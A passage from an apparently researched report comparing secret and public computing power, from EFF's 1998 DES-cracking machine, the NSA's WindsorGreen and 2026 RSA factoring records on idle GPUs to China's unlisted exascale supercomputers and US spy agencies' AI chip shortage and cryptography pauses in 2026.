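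The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that campaigns for privacy and free speech online, then built a machine to show that the officials were wrong. Building it took less than a year and cost less than $250,000. The machine had about 1,800 custom chips, mounted 64 to a board, and an ordinary personal computer that controlled them and checked possible answers. On 15 July 1998, after 56 hours, it found the key in another of RSA's contests. By then, more than 37,000 search units on the chips were working, and together they tested over 92 billion keys a second, according to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, a page by the machine's designers.

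EFF was somewhat lucky to find the key in 56 hours. It gives the machine's speed during the search as 88 billion keys a second, so the machine had tried only a quarter of the possible keys. Searching all of them would have taken about nine and a half days, and the average search would have taken a little under five. Each search unit tried about 2.5 million keys a second, only two and a half times the speed that Diffie and Hellman had assumed for a whole chip in 1977. Eleven such machines would have matched their design and cost at most $2.75 million, probably much less, since most of EFF's money went on designing the first one.

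A later contest allows a rough comparison with ordinary computers. In January 1999 the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers together found a key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, and were testing 245 billion keys a second at the end, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*. If the machine was running at its earlier speed, the personal computers averaged about 1.5 million keys a second each, and one custom chip was more than thirty times as fast. Some of the volunteers' computers were old or busy with other tasks, so the chip's advantage over a new computer would have been smaller.

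The custom machine was also easier to keep secret. Diffie pointed out that nobody can conceal a search that runs on thousands of strangers' computers, so such a search is no use against real secret messages. A spy agency has to run the search on hardware it controls, and a machine that fits in one room is easy to control and hide.

The NSA could certainly have done what a small nonprofit could do in 1998, and almost certainly years earlier. Its parallel supercomputer Frostburg alone cost 25 times the price of Wiener's machine. The agency also had experienced designers, a chip plant and a reason to want messages encrypted with DES, which 281 foreign products used by the end of 1997.

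None of this proves that the NSA built a machine for breaking DES, and no released document describes one. EFF was careful to call its own machine the "first unclassified hardware" for the job. The agency may have found that its most important targets did not use DES, or that stealing keys was cheaper than searching for them. The official denials do not help settle the question, because officials had the same reason to make them whether or not the machine existed.

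### WindsorGreen

In December 2016, an American security researcher was using Shodan, a search engine for Internet-connected devices, and found a backup drive that New York University had mistakenly left without a password. It held hundreds of pages about WindsorGreen, a codebreaking computer that was a joint project of the university, IBM and the Defense Department. The Intercept's *NYU Accidentally Exposed Military Code-Breaking Computer Project to Entire Internet* (2017) describes the documents, which date from 2005 to 2012. The computer could not have been ready before 2014.

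The documents do not name the NSA as the customer. The Intercept infers the agency's role from the machine's purpose and from files that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked. One of those files describes Cyclops, an apparent predecessor of the machine, as a joint development of the NSA and IBM.

WindsorGreen used a custom chip, redesigned from the one in an earlier computer, WindsorBlue. The designers planned to shrink the chip's features from 90 nanometers to 32. They expected at least twice the performance from half the area, which is at least four times the performance per unit of area, and hoped to halve the power consumption as well. Shrinking the features that much allows up to eight times as many transistors in the same area, so the planned improvement was no greater than the chip industry's general progress made possible. The computer's advantage came from its specialized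 circuits rather than a secret manufacturing process.

Two outside experts thought this advantage was large. Çetin Kaya Koç, a cryptographer at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said the machine was beyond anything available commercially or to academics. The hardware researcher Andrew Huang guessed it would easily beat the supercomputers on the public TOP500 list at codebreaking. He spoke of "many orders of magnitude", but elsewhere made what he called a wild guess that the machine was about a hundred times better against some kinds of encryption. Both experts were comparing a special-purpose machine with general-purpose ones, so their estimates don't measure how far ahead it was of another country's custom hardware. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who had commented on EFF's machine in 1998, called the story "frustratingly short on details" in *NSA Brute-Force Keysearch Machine*,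 a post on his blog Schneier on Security.

Adding seven bits to a key is enough to cancel even a hundredfold gain, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A machine that could search all the DES keys in one second would need about 150 trillion years to search all the keys of a 128-bit cipher. Huang made the same point about RSA, another encryption system, whose users could gain far more security by moving from 1,024-bit to 4,096-bit keys than the machine could take away.

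Passwords are a more promising target, because people choose short ones and are slow to change their habits. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, was considering buying a WindsorBlue to attack them in 2012, because its password recovery service was receiving rapidly growing amounts of encrypted traffic and its targets were choosing better passwords. Norway's intelligence service bought a system based on WindsorBlue, so the United States was sharing the design with its allies, which made it harder to keep secret. The Norwegian purchase became public in 2014 through one of Snowden's documents, more than two years before anyone found the drive in New York.

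### Factoring on idle processors

The public records for breaking RSA give a more recent comparison between custom and mass-produced hardware. An RSA key includes a large public number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read messages encrypted with that key. In 1991, a company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of such numbers as a challenge.

The number field sieve, the best known method for numbers of this size, works very differently from trying keys. A long search called sieving collects many numbers that break down entirely into small primes. A huge matrix calculation then combines them to reveal the two secret primes. In 2020 a team used this method to factor RSA-250, an 829-bit number, with open-source software on tens of thousands of machines. The work took about 2,700 core-years, or that many years on one core of an ordinary processor,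 according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020).

That record stood for six years and then was broken twice in September 2026. On 3 September Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of RSA-260 (862 bits). On 19 September Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic factored RSA-896 (896 bits) and posted both primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), AI coding agents adapted existing open-source software to run on idle graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI.

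Lu estimated the work at 4,900 GPU-days, or 13.5 GPU-years, in a write-up quoted on Hacker News. It would have cost about $400,000 at market prices, but Lu used capacity that the company could not use for anything else. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used about 30 GPU-years over ten days. That is an average of about 1,100 GPUs at a time, and would have cost about $900,000 at the price Lu assumed.

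Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, said in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computing as RSA-250. On ordinary processors that would be about 8,100 core-years. By that estimate, each GPU replaced about 600 processor cores, though some of the gain may have come from better software. By the formula in John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored*, breaking an RSA key of this size is about as hard as searching for a 74-bit key. EFF's 1998 machine would have needed about 6,500 years to try that many keys.

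These records came from better engineering, and the underlying mathematics did not change. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such attacks, estimates that a 2,048-bit key, the usual size today, is about 35 billion times harder to break than RSA-896. Older 1,024-bit keys are in more danger, and Weis thinks many organizations with large numbers of data-center GPUs could now break them. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents found two ways to make attacks on these keys cheaper (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

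The September results also show that a public record can be a poor guide to hidden capacity. For six years the largest number that anyone had publicly factored was 829 bits long. Large companies had enough GPUs to factor a larger one well before September 2026, but nobody had adapted the software and used the idle chips. A government agency with a few thousand GPUs and good programmers could have passed the public record earlier without designing any hardware, and outsiders would not have noticed.

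### Custom chips and AI chips

Custom hardware is still faster at a simple, fixed task. Bitcoin miners, who compute one function over and over, gave up GPUs for custom chips more than ten years ago. An agency that wanted to search for passwords could probably gain a similar advantage today. A fixed design is riskier for more complicated methods such as factoring, which need a lot of memory and which programmers keep improving. Its makers could spend years on it while others improved the software for chips already on sale.

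The more serious limit is that the other side can easily respond by moving to longer keys. Once users did so, a machine built for DES lost most of its value against new messages, however far ahead of other machines it was. It could still read old messages that an agency had stored, and those of people who were slow to change. Diffie expected DES to remain in use for decades because so many organizations had invested in it. The lead in speed could therefore remain useful for years, but only against a shrinking group of targets.

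AI chips are specialized too, but in a way that avoids most of these problems. They are built mainly to multiply large grids of numbers, which nearly all current AI models require, so researchers can usually run a new model on the same chips. Chipmakers also spread the cost of each design over millions of chips, while the NSA's devices were one-offs. A government that designed its own general AI chip would compete with products that already have most of the benefits of specialization.

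A government could try for a larger gain by making a chip that runs only one kind of model, or even a single model. Such a chip would be much closer to the old codebreaking devices and would carry the same risk that it might be obsolete by the time it was delivered. The DES machine also does not show that a government could easily hide a leading AI system. A key search needed only about 1,800 chips and a personal computer, because the search ended as soon as one chip found the key. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of much larger chips working together for weeks or months.

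## China's supercomputers missing from the public rankings

In 2021 China was probably running the world's two fastest general-purpose computers, but it had entered neither in the TOP500, the public ranking in which the NSA's Frostburg had once come third. Each could run at more than one exaflop (10¹⁸ operations a second). Outsiders learned of the machines within months, mostly from people who had built or used them.

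### A voluntary list

The TOP500 list has come out every June and November since 1993. It ranks computers by a single test, High Performance Linpack, in which a machine solves a huge set of linear equations using 64-bit arithmetic, accurate to about 16 decimal digits. Solving *n* equations takes about ⅔*n*³ operations. The computer's owner chooses *n*, runs the test and submits the result.

A serious entry in the TOP500 list occupies the whole machine. LineShine, the Chinese computer that took first place in June 2026, solved 37.6 million equations at 2.198 exaflops, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) and its entry in the list. That is about 3.6 × 10²² operations, which take four and a half hours at that speed. The equations' coefficients alone would have filled 11 petabytes of the machine's memory, which totals roughly 13 petabytes according to *Report On The Chinese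 LineShine System* (2026) by Dongarra, the list's co-founder.

Submitting results to the public rankings is voluntary, so a machine's absence doesn't prove that it is secret. The Next Platform (2025) lists China's national laboratories and a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois among those that don't submit results. Most companies with giant AI clusters don't submit results either, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

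China used to hold first place on the list, with Tianhe-2 from 2013 to 2015 and Sunway TaihuLight, at 93 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), from June 2016 until June 2018. Meanwhile, the United States restricted chip sales to Chinese supercomputer builders. In 2015 it stopped Intel from supplying an upgrade for Tianhe-2, and in 2019 it restricted a Chinese company that made processors under license from the American chipmaker AMD.

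The first known withdrawals came in 2019. Data Center Dynamics repeats a report that China provisionally entered two machines that year, at about 260 and 315 petaflops, and withdrew them before the ranking came out. Either would have beaten the official leader, the American machine Summit, at 148.6 petaflops.

Other Chinese computers stayed on the list. Chik reported in *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* that China still had more entries than any other country when the American machine Frontier took first place in 2022. The missing machines would have ranked at the top, and Dongarra told Chik that their absence distorted the historical record the list was supposed to provide.

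### Wuxi and Tianjin

One of the two undeclared machines, the successor to TaihuLight, is at the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi. Outsiders call it OceanLight. The other is at the national center in Tianjin and belongs to the Tianhe line, which the National University of Defense Technology designs.

Scientists who used the Wuxi machine published its main specifications. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that ran on 107,520 nodes, each with one Chinese-designed SW26010P processor. The processor has six groups of cores, each with one managing core and 64 calculating cores, for a total of 390 cores per chip and 41,932,800 across all the nodes. The program simulated a quantum computer and took 304 seconds to finish a task that Google had said would take an ordinary supercomputer 10,000 years. On a larger problem, it reached 1.2 exaflops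 in 32-bit arithmetic and 4.4 exaflops in mixed 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The paper won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, the best-known award for work on supercomputers.

Neither figure is a TOP500 score, because the list's benchmark, Linpack, uses 64-bit arithmetic. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (Guo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives the chip's 64-bit peak as 13.824 trillion operations a second, and its efficiency figures imply the same peak for 32-bit. At that rate, 107,520 chips have a peak of 1.49 exaflops in either format, and the quantum simulation ran at about 81% of that peak. 64-bit numbers take twice as much memory traffic as 32-bit ones, but Linpack needs relatively little memory traffic, so a score above one exaflop is easy to believe.

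The Linpack scores are hearsay. In October 2021 The Next Platform, a trade publication, cited an anonymous source who said both machines had passed one exaflop in March. That November David Kahaner, who ran a program that tracks Asian technology, gave fuller figures at SC21, the main American supercomputing conference. According to Data Center Dynamics, Kahaner had heard the Tianhe's score only two days earlier, and its builders had finished the machine at the end of October.

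| | Sunway, Wuxi | Tianhe, Tianjin |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, from papers | SW26010P, 390 cores | MT-3000, 1,648 cores |
| Nodes, from papers | 107,520 | more than 110,000 |
| 64-bit peak, from papers | 1.5 exaflops | 1.6 exaflops |
| 64-bit peak, from Kahaner | 1.3 exaflops | 1.7 exaflops |
| Linpack score, from Kahaner | 1.05 exaflops | 1.3 exaflops |

If Kahaner's scores are right, the Tianhe was almost three times as fast as Japan's Fugaku, then the official leader, and 14 times as fast as the best Chinese machine on the list. Frontier overtook the Sunway in May 2022 with a first score of 1.1 exaflops, 14 months after the reported Linpack run. The Tianhe would have kept first place until the American El Capitan entered the list in November 2024.

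The papers are better evidence than the talk, but they contain errors. Guo and colleagues give the Wuxi machine 102,400 nodes, about 5% fewer than Liu's team had used. *PWDFT-SW* (2024) reports that another program ran on 399,360 nodes, almost four times as many as the machine has. That number is exactly 1,024 nodes times 390 cores per node, so it is almost certainly a count of cores, which would mean the program used about 1% of the machine.

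The public knows less about the Tianhe. Kahaner described its processor as a Phytium chip with a separate accelerator, but *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) describes a single chip, the MT-3000, with 16 ordinary cores and four clusters of simpler cores. The node count and the peak of 1.6 exaflops come from *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports simulations of the aging of reactor steel on both undeclared machines.

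Analysts have even disagreed about where the Tianhe is. In December 2023 the national center in Guangzhou announced a computer called Tianhe Xingyi, and The Next Platform concluded it had wrongly placed the exascale Tianhe in Tianjin. TechRadar reports that The Next Platform had estimated that machine at 2.05 exaflops peak and 1.57 on Linpack. The Guangzhou center promised only twice the performance of Tianhe-2, which had a peak of about 0.1 exaflops even after an upgrade. There are probably two machines, one in each city, so a paper that names only "Tianhe-3" could be referring to either. The one in Guangzhou may have started out much smaller than the estimate.

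### How the machines came to light

China had announced the program long before it stopped discussing it publicly. Its supercomputing centers showed prototypes, and the director of the Jinan center expected a full Sunway exascale system in late 2020 or early 2021, according to TOP500's news pages. Anyone who had followed the program therefore knew roughly what to look for and when, and the reported Linpack run in March 2021 fit that schedule.

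The scientists supplied most of the other information. In August 2021, two months before the press reports, *Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Frustrated Quantum Spin System* (2021) described the new Sunway processor and included a diagram. The Gordon Bell Prize then gave users a strong reason to publish the size and speed of the whole machine, because the judges compare them. Liu's paper opens with a table of both. The Next Platform called such papers a "soft announce". The publication had received its first hint in April 2021 from someone at a Chinese center who was unhappy that so much engineering work would get no recognition abroad.

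In 2023 a Chinese project wanted 360,000 node-hours of computing to model wind, little more than three hours on the whole Tianhe. Purchasing rules required it to justify buying without competition, so it stated in a public notice that only the Tianjin center could offer MT-3000 processors. The notice, which The Next Platform found and quoted, is the best reason to think that Tianjin has its own machine.

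### Why China kept quiet

People in the field most often cite American sanctions as the reason for the absence. In April 2021, a month after the reported Linpack runs, the United States restricted dealings with the laboratories and suppliers behind both machines. James Lin, vice director of the supercomputing center at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, discussed the subject openly at a conference in Hamburg in June 2026, showing a slide that matched Chinese entries in the TOP500 with institutions on the Entity List, the US government's list of organizations that American companies need a license to supply. In *ISC'26 recap*, an account of the conference, the American supercomputing specialist Lockwood (2026) takes Lin's point to be that Washington had turned the ranking into a "hitlist".

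This explanation fits the withdrawals of 2019 better than the centers' silence in 2021, because they had less to lose by publishing once the United States had restricted them anyway.

In 2021 The Next Platform asked people who led supercomputing at national laboratories in the United States, Japan and Europe about China's absence from the ranking. They were baffled, and the explanations its sources offered were outsiders' guesses. Some suspected that China didn't want to take first place and then lose it within months to Frontier, which most people expected on the November 2021 list. Frontier was late, so China would have led for longer. Another guess was that China hoped to make the ranking worthless by staying away, since the Americans could hardly boast of winning if their only real rival had not taken part.

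Lockwood quotes Dongarra's remark in the New York Times that, on a visit to China, he heard LineShine's designers felt free to enter it in the rankings because they had built it without government money. This implies that builders of state-funded machines did not feel free to enter theirs. Lockwood doubts that LineShine was built without government money, because its processor is so specialized that nobody else is likely to use it. Lockwood also heard that the designers had to fight officials for permission. Both accounts suggest that officials kept engineers from publishing when they wanted to. Fear of sanctions is still the most likely reason for the silence, at least at first.

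### LineShine

Kahaner's 2021 talk also mentioned a third exascale computer, for the national center in Shenzhen. It was due to reach two exaflops in 2022, but Kahaner expected a delay because American restrictions had affected the supplier of its processors. According to Dongarra, work on LineShine's hardware began in 2023, with a Chinese-designed processor called the LX2.

Research papers again came before the announcement. In August 2025 Guo and colleagues described tests on an "LS pilot system" of 256 nodes, each with two LX2 chips. The full machine, with 22,680 nodes, started up at the end of 2025. By the time it entered the TOP500, more papers had revealed most of its design. According to Tom's Hardware, the analyst Addison Snell said the disclosure was a surprise but the speed was not.

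The disclosure is still partial. Dongarra's report doesn't name the processor's factory or manufacturing process. It also lists a speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which AI programs often use, but Lockwood writes that the chip has no 8-bit support.

LineShine kept first place in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). But the number of Chinese systems on the list fell from 30 in June, by the count in Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), to 18 in November. The older undeclared machines are still missing, although scientists continue to publish work done on them. Five years after they started up, their reported scores would still rank them fourth and fifth. Lockwood notes that the Guangzhou center upgraded Tianhe Xingyi in 2025 and has not published the technical details.

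### Beside a company's AI cluster

Scientific and AI machines are hard to compare because their owners count different operations. A simulation of the weather or a reactor usually needs 64-bit numbers, since small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI models work well with 16 bits or fewer, and most chips can do several of these shorter operations in the time one 64-bit operation takes. The Sunway chip can do four 16-bit operations in that time, so the machine with a 64-bit peak of 1.49 exaflops has a 16-bit peak of 5.9 exaflops.

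In January 2022 Meta announced one of the largest company AI clusters of the time, with 6,080 of Nvidia's A100 chips. At the chips' rated speeds, its peak was about 1.9 exaflops in the 16-bit arithmetic used for AI and 0.12 exaflops in the 64-bit arithmetic used for science. The Wuxi machine's peak was about three times as high for AI and 12 times as high for science. Meta was already planning to expand the cluster to 16,000 chips, or 5 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, which would almost close the gap in AI.

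The Sunway was also less suited to AI than one would expect from its peak speed. When Guo and colleagues used neural networks to simulate a methane flame in a standard test case, they reached 1.18 exaflops, or 21.8% of the peak speed of the nodes they used. One obstacle was GeLU, a mathematical function that GPT-3 and many other language models use repeatedly. The chip had no special circuits for GeLU, and computing it took about half of the networks' running time until the team replaced it with a lookup table.

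By the time China declared a leading machine, companies were far ahead in AI computing. Dongarra gives LineShine's 16-bit peak as 11 exaflops, about the same as 11,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. xAI had started its Colossus cluster with around 100,000 H100s in 2024. Companies may well lead in 64-bit arithmetic too. Microsoft's Eagle, with 14,400 H100s, scored 0.56 exaflops on Linpack. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would score about 3.9 exaflops, well above LineShine. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told The Express Tribune that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the big cloud companies entered their machines.

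## American spy agencies and the shortage of AI chips in 2026

The NSA was once arguably the largest user of advanced computers in the world. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA, the CIA and other agencies could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks, because they lacked the right chips. The article also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. Its sources, current and former officials, said the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy chips and the infrastructure to run them. Congress still had to approve the money, but the administration was redirecting $800 million to get computing capacity sooner.

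### One kind of chip

The agencies lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chip, which combines an ordinary processor and GPUs in one unit. It needs a data center with an enormous power supply and special liquid cooling, and the agencies had not budgeted enough for such buildings in earlier years.

The data centers that hold classified information are physically separate from all others, follow stricter security rules and never connect to the public internet, so Amazon and the other companies that run them cannot simply convert a commercial site. The Times expected a significant delay in easing the shortage even if the money came at once. The agencies could move some problems to unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets.

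Anthropic's Mythos model offered a way around the shortage because it worked on the previous generation of chips, though it ran more efficiently on the new ones. However, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain threat after the company refused to let the military put its models to "any lawful use". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorized the NSA to keep using Mythos anyway, under a contract that would keep the model away from Americans' data. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, which was a second reason the agency could not use that company's models.

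The officials described a shortage of capacity for running models that companies had already trained. The agencies wanted the models for jobs such as finding intercepts that analysts had overlooked, which is close to what Harvest did with its seven million messages. Training a leading model would take far more chips, and nobody in the article mentioned an agency trying to train one.

### What Congress did

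Congress handles such requests in two steps. Authorization bills set policy and limits, and appropriations bills provide the money. Most of the sums for the spy agencies in both kinds of bill are classified.

The Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 3 on 20 May to approve its authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains only one overall sum, the administration's request of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program, the main intelligence budget. The $9 billion would equal 11% of that, but outsiders cannot tell whether the total includes it. The committee put its own figures in a classified annex. The bill's eleven public sections on AI cover matters such as testing, labeling and exports, and none provides for buying chips.

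The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its version of the intelligence bill on 20 July and announced a significant increase in funding for access to leading AI models. The unclassified text gives no further detail about the money, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). "Access" could just as easily mean paying AI companies to use their models as buying chips.

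On 15 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft of the defense bill, which also funds the intelligence agencies. *Defense, 2027*, the committee's summary of the bill, puts the total at nearly $1.1 trillion. $9 billion is less than 1% of that and could easily be included in a classified line. It is unclear from these documents whether Congress approved all, part or none of the request.

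### Computers that belong to someone else

The agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. In 2025 Amazon announced it would spend $50 billion upgrading its government cloud services, more than five times the secret request. Anthropic's Claude reached the Defense Department's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Amazon and the software company Palantir, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic supplied the model, Palantir operated the secure software, and Amazon operated the cloud services underneath it.

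In July 2026 two more companies announced that they would supply this market: CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to the largest AI companies, and Leidos, a government contractor. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that CoreWeave will install its AI cloud inside the sealed facilities where agencies store and study classified intelligence. Leidos will handle accreditation, secure design and cyber operations, and will adapt the system to each agency's needs.

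Constantin thinks the real constraint is security clearance rather than chips. The officials who spoke to the Times complained about chips, but the two accounts are compatible, because the NSA could not use a Grace Blackwell for secret work until it was in an officially accredited building with enough power and the right cooling.

The NSA worried about its suppliers in 1995, but it owned its Crays and could have kept using them if Cray Research had failed. In 2026, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to a newer Anthropic model, Mythos 5, during Anthropic's dispute with the administration over export controls, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

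The agencies have some AI hardware of their own. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, has built a GPU system called the Ultra Dense Environment, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*. The office uses it to check AI models before relying on them, which does not require a very large machine.

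### Testing the companies' models

The NSA also tests AI models for the rest of the government. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary program in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to qualify.

The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference later that year, "We want access to all the models." He did not name the companies involved or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. Defense One points out that access can take several forms. The NSA might run a copy of a model inside a government facility, which would need classified computing capacity, or use the model through a service that the company controls, which would not.

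The June order forbids the government to require licenses or approval for new models, but officials seem to have gone further in practice. In the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and likened the arrangement to a secret system of regulation. interstice (2026), who reposted the article on the forum LessWrong, took this to mean that the NSA itself had rejected the models. VandeHei attributed the decisions only to the administration and did not name the models.

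### The weaknesses of December 2026

During the Cold War, outsiders learned about the NSA's codebreaking decades late, if at all, but in 2026 companies had to tell the NSA about an advance in codebreaking.

According to VandeHei, the private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a government AI testing office that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

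On 3 December, The New York Times reported the NSA's role in the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Three days later, a Reuters report, also published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two anonymous sources who said that Google had paused as well, in November. One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

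By then the NSA and several technology companies had announced, on 2 December, that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than people had believed. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to newer encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so outsiders cannot work out how much computing an attack would take.

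Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering much tighter rules. People in the AI industry might need a security clearance to do sensitive work on cryptography. Companies might have to limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses, and to give the NSA the first look at any significant finding. The agency had shown these proposals to the companies, but Geo News says Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

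The government has often required clearances from company employees who work on its secrets, but it has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Four months earlier, the Senate Intelligence Committee had recommended faster clearances for AI researchers so that officials could tell them more about foreign threats. Under the NSA's proposals, a researcher without a clearance could not do the work. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might even lose access to their own results.

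Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted that the government should decide who does such research and who sees the results. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, predicted that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would carry on: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The timing gives his prediction some support. One source put Anthropic's loss at nearly two months of work, and by some estimates Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. In the 1990s the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption programs.

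### Behind, or out of sight?

The simplest explanation is that the agencies have fallen behind the companies in AI. The best evidence is the exception the White House made for Anthropic. It let the NSA rely on a company that the Pentagon was treating as a threat, and it probably would not have done so if the agency had an equally good model of its own. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist at the NSA, told the Times that the agencies needed the best chips, models and talent "on a timeline that matches the threat". The White House refused to discuss the shortage and dismissed the report's claims as unverified.

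The discoveries in cryptography support the same conclusion, though less clearly. VandeHei writes that the companies' news "spooked" the NSA, but the agency would not have said so if it had already known about the weaknesses. If it had been secretly using them to read messages, it would also have wanted the companies to stop looking.

The public warning is harder to reconcile with that idea, because it pushed everyone, including the NSA's targets, toward encryption that the weaknesses do not affect. The agency may have decided that the secret was lost once two companies had found it, but the simpler explanation is that the agency really was surprised.

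The shortage may reveal little about the NSA's own machines, because it concerned one kind of chip in clouds that several agencies share. A codebreaking computer such as WindsorGreen could not run ChatGPT however powerful it was, so the NSA could own an excellent one and still badly need Grace Blackwells.

The direct evidence for undisclosed systems is thin. Kosiba said that the NSA had used AI in various forms for decades, and VandeHei writes that some of the best tools at Fort Meade have long been highly classified. Both statements could be true of an agency with modest computers. In its bill, the House committee complained that a "significant" amount of intelligence funding was missing from the budget documents that Congress receives. Some of that money could be for a secret machine, but the complaint covers all 18 intelligence agencies, and poor bookkeeping would explain much of it, since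 only one of them has ever received a clean audit, according to Federal News Network.

The shortage is evidence against the NSA having a large hidden stock of the newest AI chips, though not against it having custom codebreaking hardware. If the agency had owned such a stock, it could have prepared to run the latest models on those chips, and the officials seeking $9 billion would have had a weaker case. Those officials might not have known about the chips, but a program that secret would have been little help to the analysts who needed the models.

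## What the cases have in common: size of the lead, secrecy and results

This table compares the main cases, from the first codebreaking computer to the chip shortage of 2026. The third column compares each machine with the best one on sale at the time or, for China, with the official leader of the TOP500. The last three columns describe what outsiders knew in each machine's first years of service.

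| Case | Kind of lead | Size of the lead | Until others could buy its equal | Did outsiders know it existed? | Did they know its size or design? | Did they know its use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, 1950 | Earlier delivery | No equal on sale yet | About 1 year | No | Only through a commercial copy | No |
| Sled, 1953 | Unique device | Probably over 1,000 times faster at matching letters | At most 23 years | No | No | No |
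| Harvest, 1962 | Unique machine | Probably tens of times faster at searching text, no faster at arithmetic | At most 14 years | Yes | Yes | No |
| NSA's whole stock, 1968 | Larger stock | More than 100 computers | No wait for anyone with the money | In general terms | No | In general terms |
| Cray X-MP, 1983 | Earlier delivery | Same model as other buyers | Under 1 year | They could guess | Yes, for the model | In general terms |
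| WindsorGreen, 2014 at the earliest | Unique device | Perhaps 100 times faster against some ciphers | Never on open sale | Only after a leak | Only after a leak | Only after a leak |
| Sunway and Tianhe, 2021 | Unique machines | 2 to 3 times the official leader | 1 to 3 years | Within months | Roughly | Yes |
| US spy agencies' AI chips, 2026 | None | Behind the companies | Companies already had them | Yes | No | Partly |

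The longest leads came from machines that hardly anyone else wanted. Another customer could have asked IBM for a second Harvest in 1963, but none did, so its 14-year lead reflects a lack of demand as well as IBM's skill. The figures for Sled and Harvest are upper limits, because both are measured to the Cray-1 of 1976 and a commercial computer may have caught up sooner. When weather centers or film studios wanted the same machine as the NSA, the agency's lead lasted a year or less.

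The largest multiples are the least certain. Sled's multiple depends on a top speed, Harvest's on an estimate, and WindsorGreen's on a figure that its author called a wild guess. The agency's short leads depend on delivery dates, which are harder to get wrong. If the scores that one conference speaker had heard secondhand are right, China led for longer, in a kind of computing that many others wanted.

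### A dominant buyer?

The nuclear weapons laboratories have at least as good a claim as the NSA to being the dominant buyer of early supercomputers, even though the NSA had five acres of machines and the laboratories started later. Until 1952 the laboratories had no electronic computers of their own. They ran calculations on SEAC, which the codebreakers also borrowed, and on a Univac still on the factory floor in Philadelphia, according to the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), whose history of the industry draws on the economist Kenneth Flamm.

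The National Research Council calls the NSA the primary sponsor of the most powerful computers for most of the 1950s, citing two Philco computers and a share in Stretch. "Sponsor" is more accurate than "buyer", because the agency took only one Solo from Philco and turned down IBM's offer of the first Stretch. It then paid for design studies and, later, for Harvest. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission set up its own research program, under which it ordered Stretch from IBM and another very fast machine, LARC, from Sperry Rand. From then on, the commission's laboratories were at least as important as customers as the NSA was.

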